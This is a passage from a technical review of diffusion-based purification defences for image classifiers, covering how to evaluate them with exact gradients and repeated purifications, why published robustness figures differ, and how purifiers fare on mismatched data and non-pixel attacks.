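Voting over repeated purifications makes each image's more common outcome more likely. It helps when most attacked images are still classified correctly more than half the time, and hurts when most are not. Averaging the classifier's outputs has much the same effect. In Du and colleagues' PGD tests of DiffPure, going from one purification to 50 raised accuracy from 70.00% to 77.65% under the weaker l2 attack and lowered it from 43.53% to 41.76% under the l-infinity attack.

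Using more purifications per image also makes a test more repeatable. Du and colleagues ran three trials on the same 60 images. With one purification per image, the results were 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%, a standard deviation of more than five points. With 50, the standard deviation was 1.67 points.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue for the strictest of the three scores because an attacker trying to get past a login check can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one success. They purify each attacked image ten times and count it as robust only if it is classified correctly every time. They also prove that an unbiased estimate of the risk from M submissions requires at least M evaluations per image. With one evaluation per image, a tester can't distinguish a defence that always protects half the images from one that protects every image half the time, and the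 second would fail on almost every image within ten tries.

Their attack, DiffHammer, also averages gradients differently. They suspect that different purifications of one image are often vulnerable to different perturbations. If so, the ordinary average mixes conflicting directions and progress stalls. DiffHammer gives more weight to the purifications that share a weakness. The results below compare DiffHammer with PGD as attacks on DiffPure, using 512 CIFAR-10 images and a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16.

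| Test | Average over ten purifications | All ten correct |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| PGD | 52.73% | 31.05% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% |

In the row without an attack, almost a quarter of images get a wrong label at least once in ten purifications, so the 22.66% reflects errors DiffPure makes on unaltered images as well as the effect of the attack. It's a fair estimate of what a persistent attacker could achieve, but a poor comparison with the accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier, which always gives the same answer for the same image.

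Wang and colleagues, like Lee and Kim, found that purification can weaken a classifier that is already robust. One adversarially trained classifier scored 60.0% alone. With DiffPure in front of it, it averaged 51.75% under the attack that lowered its average most, and scored about 35% when it had to be right after all ten purifications.

Repeated runs can also understate the defence's accuracy. *DiffAttack* reported 46.88% for DiffPure. When Du and colleagues tested adversarial images from that attack with fresh noise, accuracy was 55.49% with one purification and 61.57% with 50. They object to counting an attack as successful as soon as any purification during it leads to a wrong label, because the error may be due to an unlucky draw of noise and the image would usually be classified correctly.

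### Errors in gradients that were supposed to be exact

By 2024 several groups were using recomputation, but their results still disagreed. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used it to show that DiffPure and GDMP, the guided method, were weaker than their designers had claimed. Kassis and colleagues then inspected the available code and concluded that every earlier implementation had faults, describing five problems.

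One problem is averaging over too few purifications. Another is a rounding discrepancy. If recomputation code stores time in a different numerical format from the one used by a widely used solver library, it evaluates the network at slightly different times during the backward pass. These differences accumulate, and for one CIFAR-10 image at DiffPure's usual setting, the resulting error was as large as the gradient itself. A third problem is failing to reproduce the random numbers from the forward pass, which is harmless for plain DiffPure but can distort the gradient of a guided purifier.

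Guided purifiers are also harder to differentiate, because the input affects the output both as the starting image and as the guide at every step. Ordinary recomputation accounts only for the starting image. Computing the guide's effect requires second derivatives, which gradient software leaves out by default. The purifier MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide, so the attacks behind its reported 92.67% robust accuracy had practically no usable gradient. Kassis and colleagues included the guide's effect in the gradient and measured 25.78% robust accuracy with a majority vote over 128 purifications, and 2.73% when all 128 had to be right.

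The fifth error is in DiffHammer. According to Kassis and colleagues, its published code runs the purifier forwards in short steps but calculates the gradient as if the steps had been longer. This would explain why Wang and colleagues measured 49.41% for guided purification under PGD, about twice what Lee and Kim had measured a year earlier, although the two tests may also have differed in their settings.

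Kassis and colleagues used corrected gradients to repeat the test from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, which purifies each attacked image 20 times and counts any error as a failure. DiffPure scored 30.86%, about 25 points lower than before. They then tested both defences against AutoAttack and scored the results in three ways.

| Scoring | DiffPure | Guided purification |
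|---|---|---|
| One purification | 48.05% | 19.53% |
| Majority of ten | 39.45% | 16.80% |
| All ten correct | 17.19% | 7.03% |

The single-purification figures come from a shorter attack, with 10 steps instead of up to 100, so the difference between the top two rows doesn't measure the effect of voting. The lower two rows use the same attack on the same defence, but DiffPure classifies about two images in five correctly under one scoring method and about one in six under the other. The sample was 256 images, and the paper gives no error bars. A 95% interval for the 39.45% figure would run from about 33% to 45%, which includes Du and colleagues' 42.75%.

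Corrected gradients clearly matter for guided purification. The evidence for DiffPure is more mixed, since its 48.05% with corrected gradients is no lower than the 46.84% Lee and Kim got with approximate ones. Kassis and colleagues also accidentally overstate one improvement. Their comparison table swaps two of Wang and colleagues' PGD results, so it lists DiffPure's earlier score when all ten purifications must be correct as 36.91% instead of 31.05%. The drop from 31.05% to 17.19% is still large.

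Kassis and colleagues also dispute that averaging conflicting gradients is a serious problem. They reran DiffHammer with corrected gradients and, scoring by majority vote, found that it fooled DiffPure on only three more of the 256 images than the ordinary attack did. Against guided purification it did worse than the ordinary attack, leaving accuracy at 25.39% rather than 16.80%. However, when all ten purifications had to be correct, DiffHammer left DiffPure's accuracy at 10.16%, seven points lower than the ordinary attack did. They attribute such differences to chance, but seven points is 18 images, which is more than chance would usually produce. Giving more weight to shared weaknesses may therefore still help an attacker who can resubmit.

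*DiffBreak* also gives a theoretical reason why purified images need not be realistic, even though a diffusion model generates them. An attacked input changes the probability of every path that denoising can take, and Kassis and colleagues prove that following the exact gradient shifts these probabilities towards paths that end in a misclassified image. The proof holds for any smooth random preprocessing step, including ones with no diffusion model, so it establishes that purifiers can be steered, but only the measurements show how far.

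### Attacks without a pixel limit, and the defenders' replies

The low-frequency attack that reduced a version of DiffPure to 0% in the TARO tests also comes from Kassis and colleagues. It limits visual change as measured by LPIPS, which compares images using a neural network's features. Even with a majority vote over 128 purifications, DiffPure's accuracy under this attack was only 2.73% on CIFAR-10 with one classifier, 3.13% with another, and 0% on ImageNet. These results can't be added to the series at 8/255, because the attacker may change pixels by more than that. They also don't favour adversarial training, since an adversarially trained classifier, apparently also protected by DiffPure, scored 0.78%.

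Wesego and Rooshenas report that TARO withstands this attack. One variant kept 90.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85.41% for an earlier optimization method. They designed TARO and tested it themselves, averaging gradients over 20 runs. TARO did much worse against pixel-limited attacks when the gradients covered every iteration, so the 90.10% result should be tested with an equally thorough attack before anyone relies on it.

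Other work on purification defences has largely accepted the criticism. *ADBM*, which proposes a retrained purifier, accepts that adjoint gradients were a flawed test, that the surrogate doesn't supply the full gradient, and that even an early test with recomputed gradients was insufficient. Like Lee and Kim, it found that adding more noise restores some of DiffPure's lost robustness. Going from 100 to 150 noising steps raised robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* also calls for better evaluation. It proposes training the denoiser on adversarial examples, which means the defence no longer uses an unmodified model.

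Kassis and colleagues still see a role for diffusion purifiers, and recommend the majority vote as the normal way to deploy one because it gives more stable answers than a single purification and needs far fewer runs than a certificate. However, the vote provides no proof of robustness.

### A test procedure

These results suggest the following order of work for anyone evaluating a diffusion purifier.

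1. Calculate exact gradients through the full purifier, by recomputation if memory is short. Check them against directly calculated gradients on a case small enough to allow it. Du and colleagues found agreement to about one part in a million. For a guided purifier, make sure that the calculation includes the guide.
2. Average each gradient over repeated purifications, at least 20 and preferably 64 or more. Save the attacked images and score them afterwards with fresh noise.
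3. State whether an answer comes from a single draw, an average or a vote, and over how many purifications. If attackers can resubmit an image, also report how many images survive that number of attempts.
4. Use several types of attack. PGD and AutoAttack can differ by 17 points on the same defence, and a test that only limits pixel changes misses smooth perturbations. Report each type separately.
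5. Give the number of images and a confidence interval. For accuracy p on n images, the 95% interval is roughly p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n). At 45% accuracy, this is about ±6 points for 256 images and ±4 for 512. Narrowing it to ±2 takes about 2,400 images. Du and colleagues needed nine days for 510, so most testers will have to accept a wide interval.
6. Report clean accuracy beside robust accuracy, on the same images and with the same scoring. If robust accuracy requires ten correct purifications out of ten, clean accuracy should too.

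## Where the measured robustness comes from

Even in the tests with exact gradients, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed in the low to mid 40s percent, whereas the accuracy of the classifier alone falls to zero. Researchers have proposed four explanations, which can all be partly true but lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The added noise makes clean and attacked images almost indistinguishable | The protection disappears if the purifier skips the noise or the attacker knows it |
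| The model returns inputs to the distribution of natural images | Purified images lie closer to the originals, or at least to natural images as a group, and the closest are the most robust |
| Random draws deny the attacker a fixed target | Robustness falls if the purifier is deterministic or the attacker knows the draws |
| The purifier compresses nearby inputs to similar outputs | Some robustness remains when the attacker knows the draws, and it grows with the compression |

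The first explanation comes from DiffPure's convergence theorem, which concerns whole collections of images and not the label of any single one.

### Random and deterministic sampling

The same diffusion model can denoise an image in several ways. Nie and colleagues compared three samplers with the same CIFAR-10 weights, using AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Sampler | Random steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
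|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's reverse process | Yes | 89.02% | 70.64% |
| Deterministic version | No | 90.79% | 39.86% |
| Langevin sampler | Yes | 87.36% | 38.54% |

The deterministic version still starts from an image with random noise added, but it drops the random term from each reverse step and halves the score term. Its robust accuracy is 31 points lower, which Nie and colleagues attribute to the reduced randomness. Randomness alone is not enough, though, because the Langevin sampler is also random and did no better. That sampler uses only the score for clean images, at t = 0, which Nie and colleagues suspect makes it less able to handle noisy or perturbed ones.

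The 31-point gap also depends on the attack, which used the adjoint gradients that later proved too weak. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* repeats the comparison with exact gradients, a smaller diffusion network and 1,024 images. The random sampler had 47.27% robust accuracy and the deterministic one 42.19%. (One passage of the paper reverses the order, but its tables agree with each other.) A longer attack lowered both figures by about six points and left the gap at five. With an EDM model, the gap was only two points, 62.50% against 60.45%. Most of the original gap therefore probably arose because the attack worked poorly against random steps.

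Adding randomness to DiffPure has a similarly modest effect. In the same paper, extra random correction steps raised robust accuracy against l-infinity attacks from 55.96% to 59.77% but lowered clean accuracy from 89.26% to 85.25%. They also slightly lowered robust accuracy against l2 attacks.

### An attacker who knows the random draws

Comparing samplers can't isolate the effect of randomness, because even the deterministic sampler starts from random noise. A more direct test is to give the attacker the random numbers. Computers generate them from a starting value called a seed, so an attacker who knows the seed can reproduce every draw. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* reports four versions of this test, all with the random sampler.

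| Draws the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Noise added before denoising | 45.41% |
| Noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

The image contains the same amount of noise in all four rows, so the differences come only from what the attacker can predict. Robustness fell by two points when the attacker knew the initial noise, twelve when the attacker knew the later noise, and thirty when the attacker knew both, so either source of randomness can partly replace the other. With the deterministic sampler, the initial noise is the only random part, and almost all of the robustness disappeared when the attacker knew it.

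These results count against the first explanation. If the initial noise protected the classifier by drowning out the perturbation, revealing that noise to the attacker should have lowered the random sampler's robustness by much more than two points.

The robust accuracy of 47.27% was measured with an attack that averaged each gradient over ten purifications. With one purification per gradient, it was 60.25%. The same purifier therefore scores about 60%, 47% or 17%, depending on how well the attacker handles its randomness. The 30-point gap between the last two figures probably overstates how much keeping the random draws secret helps against stronger attacks. An attacker who didn't know the draws reduced accuracy to 41.02% by using 200 steps instead of 20 and averaging each gradient over 20 purifications.

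Liu and Wei (2025) ran a similar test in *How Do Diffusion Models Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, using the same random draws for the attack and the evaluation. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 40 steps and exact gradients, and repeated the fixed-draw test three times. With fresh draws, robust accuracy was 71.9% when each gradient came from a single purification and 59.3% when it was averaged over 15. With fixed draws, it was 23.7%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 86%.

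The undefended classifier scores practically zero, so purification accounts for nearly all of the 23.7%. Liu and Wei contrast this figure with the roughly 70% first reported for DiffPure. The low to mid 40s found in later tests are a fairer comparison, and relative to those, fixing the random draws removes roughly half of the robustness.

On ImageNet, robust accuracy fell from 63.7% to 29.5%. That test used only 200 images. Liu and Wei lacked the computing resources for exact gradients, so they used the identity approximation, which produces weak attacks on diffusion purifiers. The true robust accuracy is therefore probably below 29.5%.

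They also found that a perturbation that fools the purifier with one set of draws usually doesn't fool it with another. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 77.4% when the draws changed between attack and evaluation. The perturbations for different draws pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average correlation of 0.08. Averaging gradients helped only a little, since the resulting perturbations had a correlation of 0.17 with those for a single set of draws. The third explanation predicts these results.

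### Purified images are farther from the originals

The second explanation has a strong form, in which the purifier recovers the original image, and a weaker form, in which it produces some natural image. Liu and Wei tested the strong form by measuring l2 distances from the original CIFAR-10 image, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The attack moved images by 1.08 on average, the added noise increased this to 8.98, and denoising reduced it to 3.65, which was still more than three times the distance after the attack alone. Structural similarity to the original also fell, from about 0.96 to between 0.80 and 0.87, depending on the sampler.

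After purification, images with small random perturbations were almost the same distance from the originals as images with adversarial ones. The purifier brought images closer to the originals only when random noise had moved them by about 4 or more. It reduced a distance of 16.1, for example, to 9.3.

Purification can increase an image's distance from the original without making it harder to classify. An attacker chooses a perturbation's direction to mislead the classifier, while the changes that purification leaves behind are mostly unrelated to the classifier's weaknesses. The purified image is also still much closer to its own original than to most others, since two random CIFAR-10 photographs are typically about 20 apart. But because the distance increases, purification can't be working by shrinking the total difference from the original.

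To test the weaker form, Liu and Wei used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two collections of images using statistics of the features a neural network computes from them. Purification brought the attacked images closer to the clean ones, as expected under the second explanation. However, the deterministic sampler brought them closest and had the lowest robust accuracy with fixed draws, 10.9%. Three samplers are too few to establish a general relationship, but the result shows that more natural-looking collections aren't necessarily more robust.

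A different method in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* leads to the same conclusion about restoration. It produces a response map, which records how each value in the purified image reacts to small changes in the input:

1. Purify the unaltered image ten times and average the results.
2. Add or subtract 16/255 at random from every value in the image, and average ten purifications of this version. Repeat this for five random patterns.
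3. Mark a value as purified if none of the five averages differs from the first by more than 2/255.
4. Mark it as smooth if all five differ by more than that in the same direction, even though the input changed in both directions. Mark all other values as sensitive.

On ImageNet images, the maps contain many smooth values and fewer purified ones. The paper concludes that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation and more often turn it in a consistent direction.

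This evidence is weaker than the distance measurements because the conclusion comes from looking at the maps, without counting each type of value. The maps also use random changes instead of attacks, and compare outputs with the purified image instead of the original.

Random error could also produce some of the smooth values, because all five comparisons use the same baseline. If the changes had no effect and the six averages differed only by chance, the baseline would be the highest or lowest of the six a third of the time, and all five differences would then have the same sign. The differences could also easily exceed the threshold. Given the variation between draws that Liu and Wei measured on CIFAR-10, an average of ten purifications has a typical error of about 0.019, more than twice 2/255. The variation may be different for ImageNet, and this problem doesn't affect deterministic purifiers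 such as JPEG compression.

### Compression

If the purifier neither restores the original image nor relies entirely on secret random draws, something else must explain the robustness that remains when the draws are fixed. Liu and Wei propose compression. They made 50 slightly perturbed versions of each of 50 CIFAR-10 images and purified every version with 50 sets of draws.

With the random draws fixed, the perturbed versions of an image were an average distance of 1.004 from their centre before purification and 0.241 after. When the draws varied and the image stayed the same, the purified images spread out to 3.282. Varying both gave nearly the same spread, 3.288. The random draws therefore determine nearly all of the difference between purified images, but for any one set of draws, nearby inputs end up close together.

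Liu and Wei define the compression rate as

‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ / ‖x − x₀‖

where x₀ is the clean image, x a perturbed version, and f the purifier with fixed draws. A rate of 0.25 means that purification shrinks the difference between the two images to a quarter. Lower values mean stronger compression. They measured the rate with random perturbations and compared it with robust accuracy under fixed draws. The table gives results for different timesteps, with the initial noise and without it.

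| Timestep (out of 1,000) | Rate, noise added | Robust accuracy | Rate, no noise added | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% | 0.461 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% | 0.248 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% | 0.195 | 34.9% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% | 0.177 | 43.0% |
| 200 | 0.187 | 39.5% | 0.174 | 46.5% |
| 300 | 0.185 | 40.2% | 0.200 | 42.6% |

Stronger compression goes with higher robust accuracy, and the relationship is similar with and without added noise. At a rate of about 0.2, the purifier with added noise scored 35.3% at timestep 150, and the one without scored 34.9% at timestep 100. The main exception is the last row without added noise, where robust accuracy is higher than the rate would suggest. Liu and Wei suspect inaccurate gradients there, which could inflate other results at high timesteps too.

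The table is further evidence against the first explanation. Skipping the initial noise improved robustness at every timestep, although the noise draws were fixed, so this comparison doesn't test whether keeping the noise secret helps. The version without initial noise probably compresses more because the network, which was trained on noisy images, removes some of the picture's own detail along with the perturbation.

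A correlation doesn't prove that compression causes the robustness, and purification compresses attacks much less than random perturbations. At timestep 100 with added noise, random perturbations shrink to 23% of their original size, while unsuccessful attacks keep 80% and successful attacks keep 99%. In an analysis of 50 images, the purifier shrank perturbations to less than a quarter of their size along over 90% of the independent directions, but enlarged them along 1.3%. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 40 of 3,072 directions, and an attacker can search for them.

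The compression rate measured along attack directions also does not predict which sampler is most robust. The deterministic sampler compressed most strongly along those directions but had the lowest robust accuracy. Compression probably helps by leaving the attacker fewer useful directions, since it barely shrinks the perturbations that succeed.

Liu and Wei also attacked the undefended classifier with perturbations reduced in proportion to the compression rate. Its robust accuracy varied over a similar range, which supports their account, but the two curves had different shapes.

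### Weaknesses that purifiers share

If random draws left the attacker nothing stable to optimize against, a perturbation developed on one purifier should rarely work on another. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tests this on 500 ImageNet images with perturbations of up to 4/255. The attack used only a diffusion purifier with three denoising steps. The attacked images then went through eight other purifiers, each followed by the same ResNet-50 classifier.

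The resulting error rates ranged from 58.0% to 96.2%, with 63.6% for DiffPure. The eight purifiers averaged 79.5%; the paper's average of 80.4% also includes the classifier without a purifier. Some of these errors would have happened without an attack, since DiffPure misclassified about 5% of unaltered pictures and a simple averaging filter misclassified 13%.

These perturbations worked without any knowledge of the target purifier or its draws. This limits the third explanation, because although some weaknesses depend on particular draws, others are common to many draws and even to different purifiers. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* had reported evidence from a smaller experiment against a direction that works for all draws. The classifier's loss rose much less when the attack averaged directions over 128 known sets of draws than when it targeted one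 set. But the experiment used a single attack step on 128 images, and a longer search might find better directions.

The error rates also give some indication of what a trained model adds. The five diffusion purifiers averaged 72.6%, while the three conventional methods (two blurring filters and JPEG compression) averaged 90.9%. The attack was developed on a diffusion purifier, which should have made the diffusion purifiers easier targets. Even so, their advantage may come partly from their greater randomness.

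### What knowledge of clean data contributes

Robust accuracy falls by half or more when the attacker knows the random draws, so much of the robustness depends on randomness. But it also depends on the diffusion model, which lets the defence use far more randomness than the classifier alone would tolerate. Because the model is trained on many noise levels, it can turn a noisy image into one that the classifier usually recognizes.

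Relying on randomness isn't a fault in itself either, since randomized smoothing's proof of robustness depends on noise that the attacker can't predict. But smoothing takes a vote over many draws, while a purifier that uses a single draw has no average to stabilize its output. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* points out that each set of draws can have sharp weaknesses even when the average over many sets is stable.

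Tests with fixed draws measure how much robustness the denoiser provides when the random draws aren't secret. At DiffPure's usual noise level, robust accuracy in these tests is 17% to 24% on CIFAR-10, much lower than adversarial training achieves, and stronger attacks could lower it further. Neither study tested a blurring filter in the same way, so it isn't clear how much of this remaining robustness requires knowledge of natural images.

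A purifier doesn't need knowledge of clean data to compress its inputs. One that turned every input into the same grey square would compress perfectly, but it would be useless. Liu and Wei therefore ask for both strong compression and high clean accuracy. Knowledge of clean data helps a purifier achieve both, because it can discard detail and substitute plausible detail that usually preserves the label.

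Training on clean data doesn't teach a diffusion model which small changes would mislead a particular classifier, and an attacker can still exploit the directions that the model fails to compress. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* reports the one available test of further training on clean data, which didn't improve robust accuracy. Accuracy stayed at 47.27% with the random sampler and fell from 43.16% to 41.41% with the deterministic one. But the model had already been trained on CIFAR-10, so it may have had little left to learn from the same images.

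## When the pretrained model does not fit the task, and how to retrain

In almost all the experiments described so far, the diffusion model and the classifier were trained on the same dataset, such as CIFAR-10. Someone who wants to protect a classifier for satellite images or skin lesions may find no matching public diffusion model. Reusing a public model trained on other images then depends on four assumptions, which the user can check before relying on the defence.

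| Assumption | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The diffusion model learned from images like those in the task | Measure accuracy on labelled task images, both unattacked and under an attack on the whole defence |
| The perturbation is a small addition to the pixel values | Attack with blur, patches, distortion and colour changes as well |
| The details that decide the label survive denoising | Compare accuracy before and after denoising for each class, at several noise levels |
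| The classifier works on denoised images | Fine-tune it on denoised images and see how much accuracy returns |

### A purifier trained on other images

Du and colleagues tested what happens when the first assumption fails. They protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with purifiers of the same discrete-time type trained on different datasets, and attacked each one using exact gradients. The table gives the results for a perturbation size of 8/255 and 50 purifications per prediction.

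| Purifier's training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.79% | 35.48% |
| CINIC-10 | 90.43% | 37.89% |
| Food pictures | 82.75% | 7.65% |

Training the purifier on food pictures lowered clean accuracy by eight points and robust accuracy by almost 28. A user who tested it only on unattacked images would have thought it fitted the task fairly well. Part of the loss may come from the diffusion model's quality rather than its subject matter, since Du and colleagues chose this type of model partly because it is quick to train.

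The CINIC-10 result is weaker evidence about mismatch because that dataset combines CIFAR-10 images with ImageNet ones, so the purifier had still trained on images that matched the task. The purifier's lead of 2.4 points is also within the sampling error for 510 images. Still, the result suggests that more varied training data needn't harm the defence, and Du and colleagues think a purifier trained on diverse data could protect classifiers for several datasets.

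Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, swapped purifiers between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has similar small images in 100 classes. Their attacks were non-adaptive, meaning the attacker targeted the classifier and ignored the purifier. These are their results for DiffPure.

| Purifier's training data | Task | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
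| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 89.58% | 89.45% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 94.50% | 69.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 61.98% | 61.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 81.00% | 40.00% |

(The paper's text and its captions disagree about the direction of one exchange. The clean accuracies fit the captions, because the unprotected classifiers score 94.78% on CIFAR-10 and 81.66% on CIFAR-100.)

With purifiers trained on the wrong dataset, robust accuracy fell by about 20 points in both directions, even under this weak attack, but clean accuracy rose almost to the level of the unprotected classifier. At the same noise level, a mismatched purifier should not preserve images better than a matched one. The mismatched purifiers may have used less noise, which would explain both changes, so the training data alone may not account for the 20-point drop. A user who chose between these purifiers by clean accuracy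 would have picked the mismatched one both times.

### A text-to-image model as a general denoiser

A diffusion model trained on a very broad collection of images might fit many tasks. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2024) tested this with randomized smoothing in *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They assumed that the user has the class names but none of the task's images.

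Many text-to-image models, including Stable Diffusion, work on a compressed code of the image, so they can't directly remove the noise that smoothing adds to the pixels. Others, such as DeepFloyd-IF, work on pixels in stages. One network generates a small picture, and further networks enlarge it. Choi and colleagues used an enlarging network as the denoiser because they expected it to reconstruct existing content more than invent new content.

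A super-resolution network takes two noisy inputs, the large image it is denoising and an enlarged copy of the small image. The defence has no small image, so Choi and colleagues used the same noisy image for both inputs. They also multiplied the second input's timestep by 1.8, which labels it as noisier than it is. An enlarged small image has less fine detail than a full-size one, and the higher timestep makes the network smooth away the excess. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, this correction raised certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5 from 16.4% to 29.2%. They chose the factor of 1.8 using a small set of ImageNet images, so the method still uses some task data.

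On ordinary photographs, the general model almost matched a specialised one at radius 0.5. With CLIP, a classifier that compares pictures with text descriptions, it certified 29.6% of ImageNet pictures, against 30.2% for the ImageNet diffusion model that Carlini and colleagues had used. With a ResNet-50 classifier, the figures were 47.0% and 49.2%. The ResNet-50 gap widened at radius 1.0, with 27.4% certified using the general model and 33.2% using the specialised one.

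Results were much worse on specialised images, even after Choi and colleagues fine-tuned the diffusion model and the classifier on generated images. The last column below shows certified accuracy divided by the accuracy of CLIP alone.

| Task | CLIP alone, no attack | Certified at radius 0.5 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight general datasets | 70.3% | 44.5% | 63% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 42.6% | 11.0% | 26% |
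| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 27.3% | 5.8% | 21% |
| Crop diseases | 20.9% | 4.3% | 21% |

CLIP classifies poorly on these three tasks even without the defence, but the defence also preserves a much smaller share of its accuracy. The diffusion model may model such images poorly, or CLIP's predictions may be less confident here, so that small denoising errors change them more often. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

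### Colour and fine detail

Nie and colleagues concede that DiffPure can't repair colour corruptions. Chen and Lu go further and claim that purification can make a classifier fail on a colour change that would otherwise be harmless. To test this, they recoloured ImageNet pictures to match the colours of 20 other photographs. Accuracy fell about twice as much with three diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure, as with MAEP, their own non-diffusion purifier.

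They attribute the difference to how people train the two kinds of model. Developers of classifiers usually recolour, rotate or blend training pictures so that the classifier learns to ignore such changes. Developers of diffusion models avoid this because the model would then generate pictures with strange colours. A classifier may therefore recognize an oddly coloured cat that a diffusion purifier changes into something closer to its training pictures.

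The loss of detail matters most when classes resemble each other. In Chen and Lu's tests with matching training data, DiffPure lowered clean accuracy by about five percentage points on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and by almost 20 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. On ImageNet, DiffPure's output had a structural similarity of 0.73 to the original images, compared with 0.93 for MAEP's.

Keeping more of the input is not enough to solve this. Chen and Lu also tested DDA, a diffusion method for restoring corrupted photographs, which steers the denoising with a low-pass-filtered copy of the input. DDA kept 77.92% clean accuracy on ImageNet but only 1.37% robust accuracy, even though the attack did not take DDA into account. Lee and Kim had found the same problem with guided purification, where an image that stays close to the input also keeps the perturbation.

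### Blur, patches and distortion

DiffPure assumes that the attacker adds a small pattern to the pixel values, which the noise DiffPure adds then hides. But an attacker can also blur a picture, bend it or cover part of it. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *NAPPure* that the pixel values may then change so much that clean pictures of several classes would be equally plausible originals.

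Nan and colleagues tested DiffPure on GTSRB, a dataset of 43 types of traffic sign, and on CIFAR-10, using 512 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels from each. The blur attack adjusted a 5-by-5 blurring filter, the patch attack painted a 7-by-7 square in the middle of the picture, and the distortion attack shifted pixels smoothly. They also developed their own method, NAPPure, in two versions. One is designed for a known type of attack, and the other allows for all four types in the table. The table gives the robust accuracies on traffic signs.

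| Attack | No defence | DiffPure | NAPPure, type known | NAPPure, any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 57.42% | 61.52% | 86.91% | 76.17% |
| Patch | 13.67% | 46.29% | 74.22% | 57.23% |
| Distortion | 1.56% | 21.88% | 51.37% | 37.37% |
| Added perturbation, 24/255 | 3.12% | 60.74% | 83.20% | 66.40% |

DiffPure hardly helped against blur on traffic signs, whose labels depend on sharp shapes. It helped more on CIFAR-10, raising accuracy from about 10% to 59.38% against blur and to 69.73% against patches. Distortion was the hardest attack for it to defend against on both datasets.

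NAPPure uses a pretrained diffusion model without changing its weights. It searches for a clean image x and a description ε of the alteration, such as a blurring filter, that together explain the picture it received. The quantity to minimize is

E‖D(x + σn; σ) − x‖² + λ₁ · φ(ε) + λ₂ · ‖x_adv − f(x, ε)‖²

where D is the denoiser, n is Gaussian noise, x_adv is the attacked picture and f applies the alteration to x. The first term is small when x looks natural to the diffusion model. The second penalizes strong alterations, and the third requires the altered version of x to match the input. The search takes 500 updates of both x and ε. If the alteration is simply an added pattern of any size, the method reduces to the older approach of making the image more probable.

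The user has to supply f, and so has to know what kinds of alteration to expect. For patches, Nan and colleagues had to train another network, because a patch's position and size can't be adjusted by gradients. They chose λ₁ and λ₂ by testing on adversarial examples. On distorted traffic signs, accuracy was 57% with the best pair of values and below 10% with several others.

The version that covers four types of alteration is the fairer test of an unexpected attack, although it still covers every type it is tested on. Against distortion on CIFAR-10, it scored 25.39%, barely above DiffPure's 23.06%. Its lead was larger on traffic signs when the attacker combined weaker forms of all four types, where it scored 54.49% and DiffPure scored 30.00%.

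All these robust accuracies are probably too high. DiffPure scored 79.10% in the ordinary CIFAR-10 test at 8/255, but attacks with exact gradients reduce its accuracy to the low to mid 40s. Nan and colleagues used a newer diffusion model, which may explain part of the difference, but a weak attack is more likely the main cause. NAPPure's scores may be inflated even more than DiffPure's, since an attacker has to calculate gradients through 500 updates.

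### Training the classifier on denoised images

When the diffusion model suits the task but the classifier misclassifies its output, the least demanding way to retrain is to fine-tune only the classifier. The user adds noise to labelled training images, denoises each with one call to the diffusion model, and continues the classifier's ordinary training on the results.

Carlini and colleagues tested fine-tuning with denoised smoothing on CIFAR-10. It raised the certified accuracy of a Wide-ResNet trained only on that dataset from 55.7% to 63.8% at an l2 radius of 0.5. A vision transformer pretrained on a much larger dataset gained less, from 63.0% to 65.5%. The smaller Wide-ResNet, once fine-tuned, had about the same certified accuracy as the transformer without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also raised the transformer's clean accuracy at the lowest noise level from 88.1% to 91.2%.

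Hedayatnia and colleagues explain why the classifier needs this training. Let ε be the noise added to an image x, on the scale where its standard deviation is 1, and let ε̂ be the diffusion model's estimate of it. Substituting the forward equation into the formula for one-shot denoising gives

x̂ = x + σ · (ε − ε̂)

The denoised image equals the original plus the error in the noise estimate times the noise level σ. Hedayatnia and colleagues call the resulting difference between denoised images and the classifier's training images a covariate shift. In their test on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the denoised images and the originals grew steadily with σ.

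A better diffusion model would reduce this error but couldn't eliminate it, because even the best one-shot estimate is an average of several plausible clean images.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses random noise, which rarely produces the most misleading denoising errors. Hedayatnia and colleagues look for these errors during training. Their objective for a classifier f with weights φ is

min over φ of E[ max over ε of −log f_φ(x̂(ε))_y ]

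where f_φ(x̂(ε))_y is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y after denoising. Finding the true maximum is impractical, so they use an approximation:

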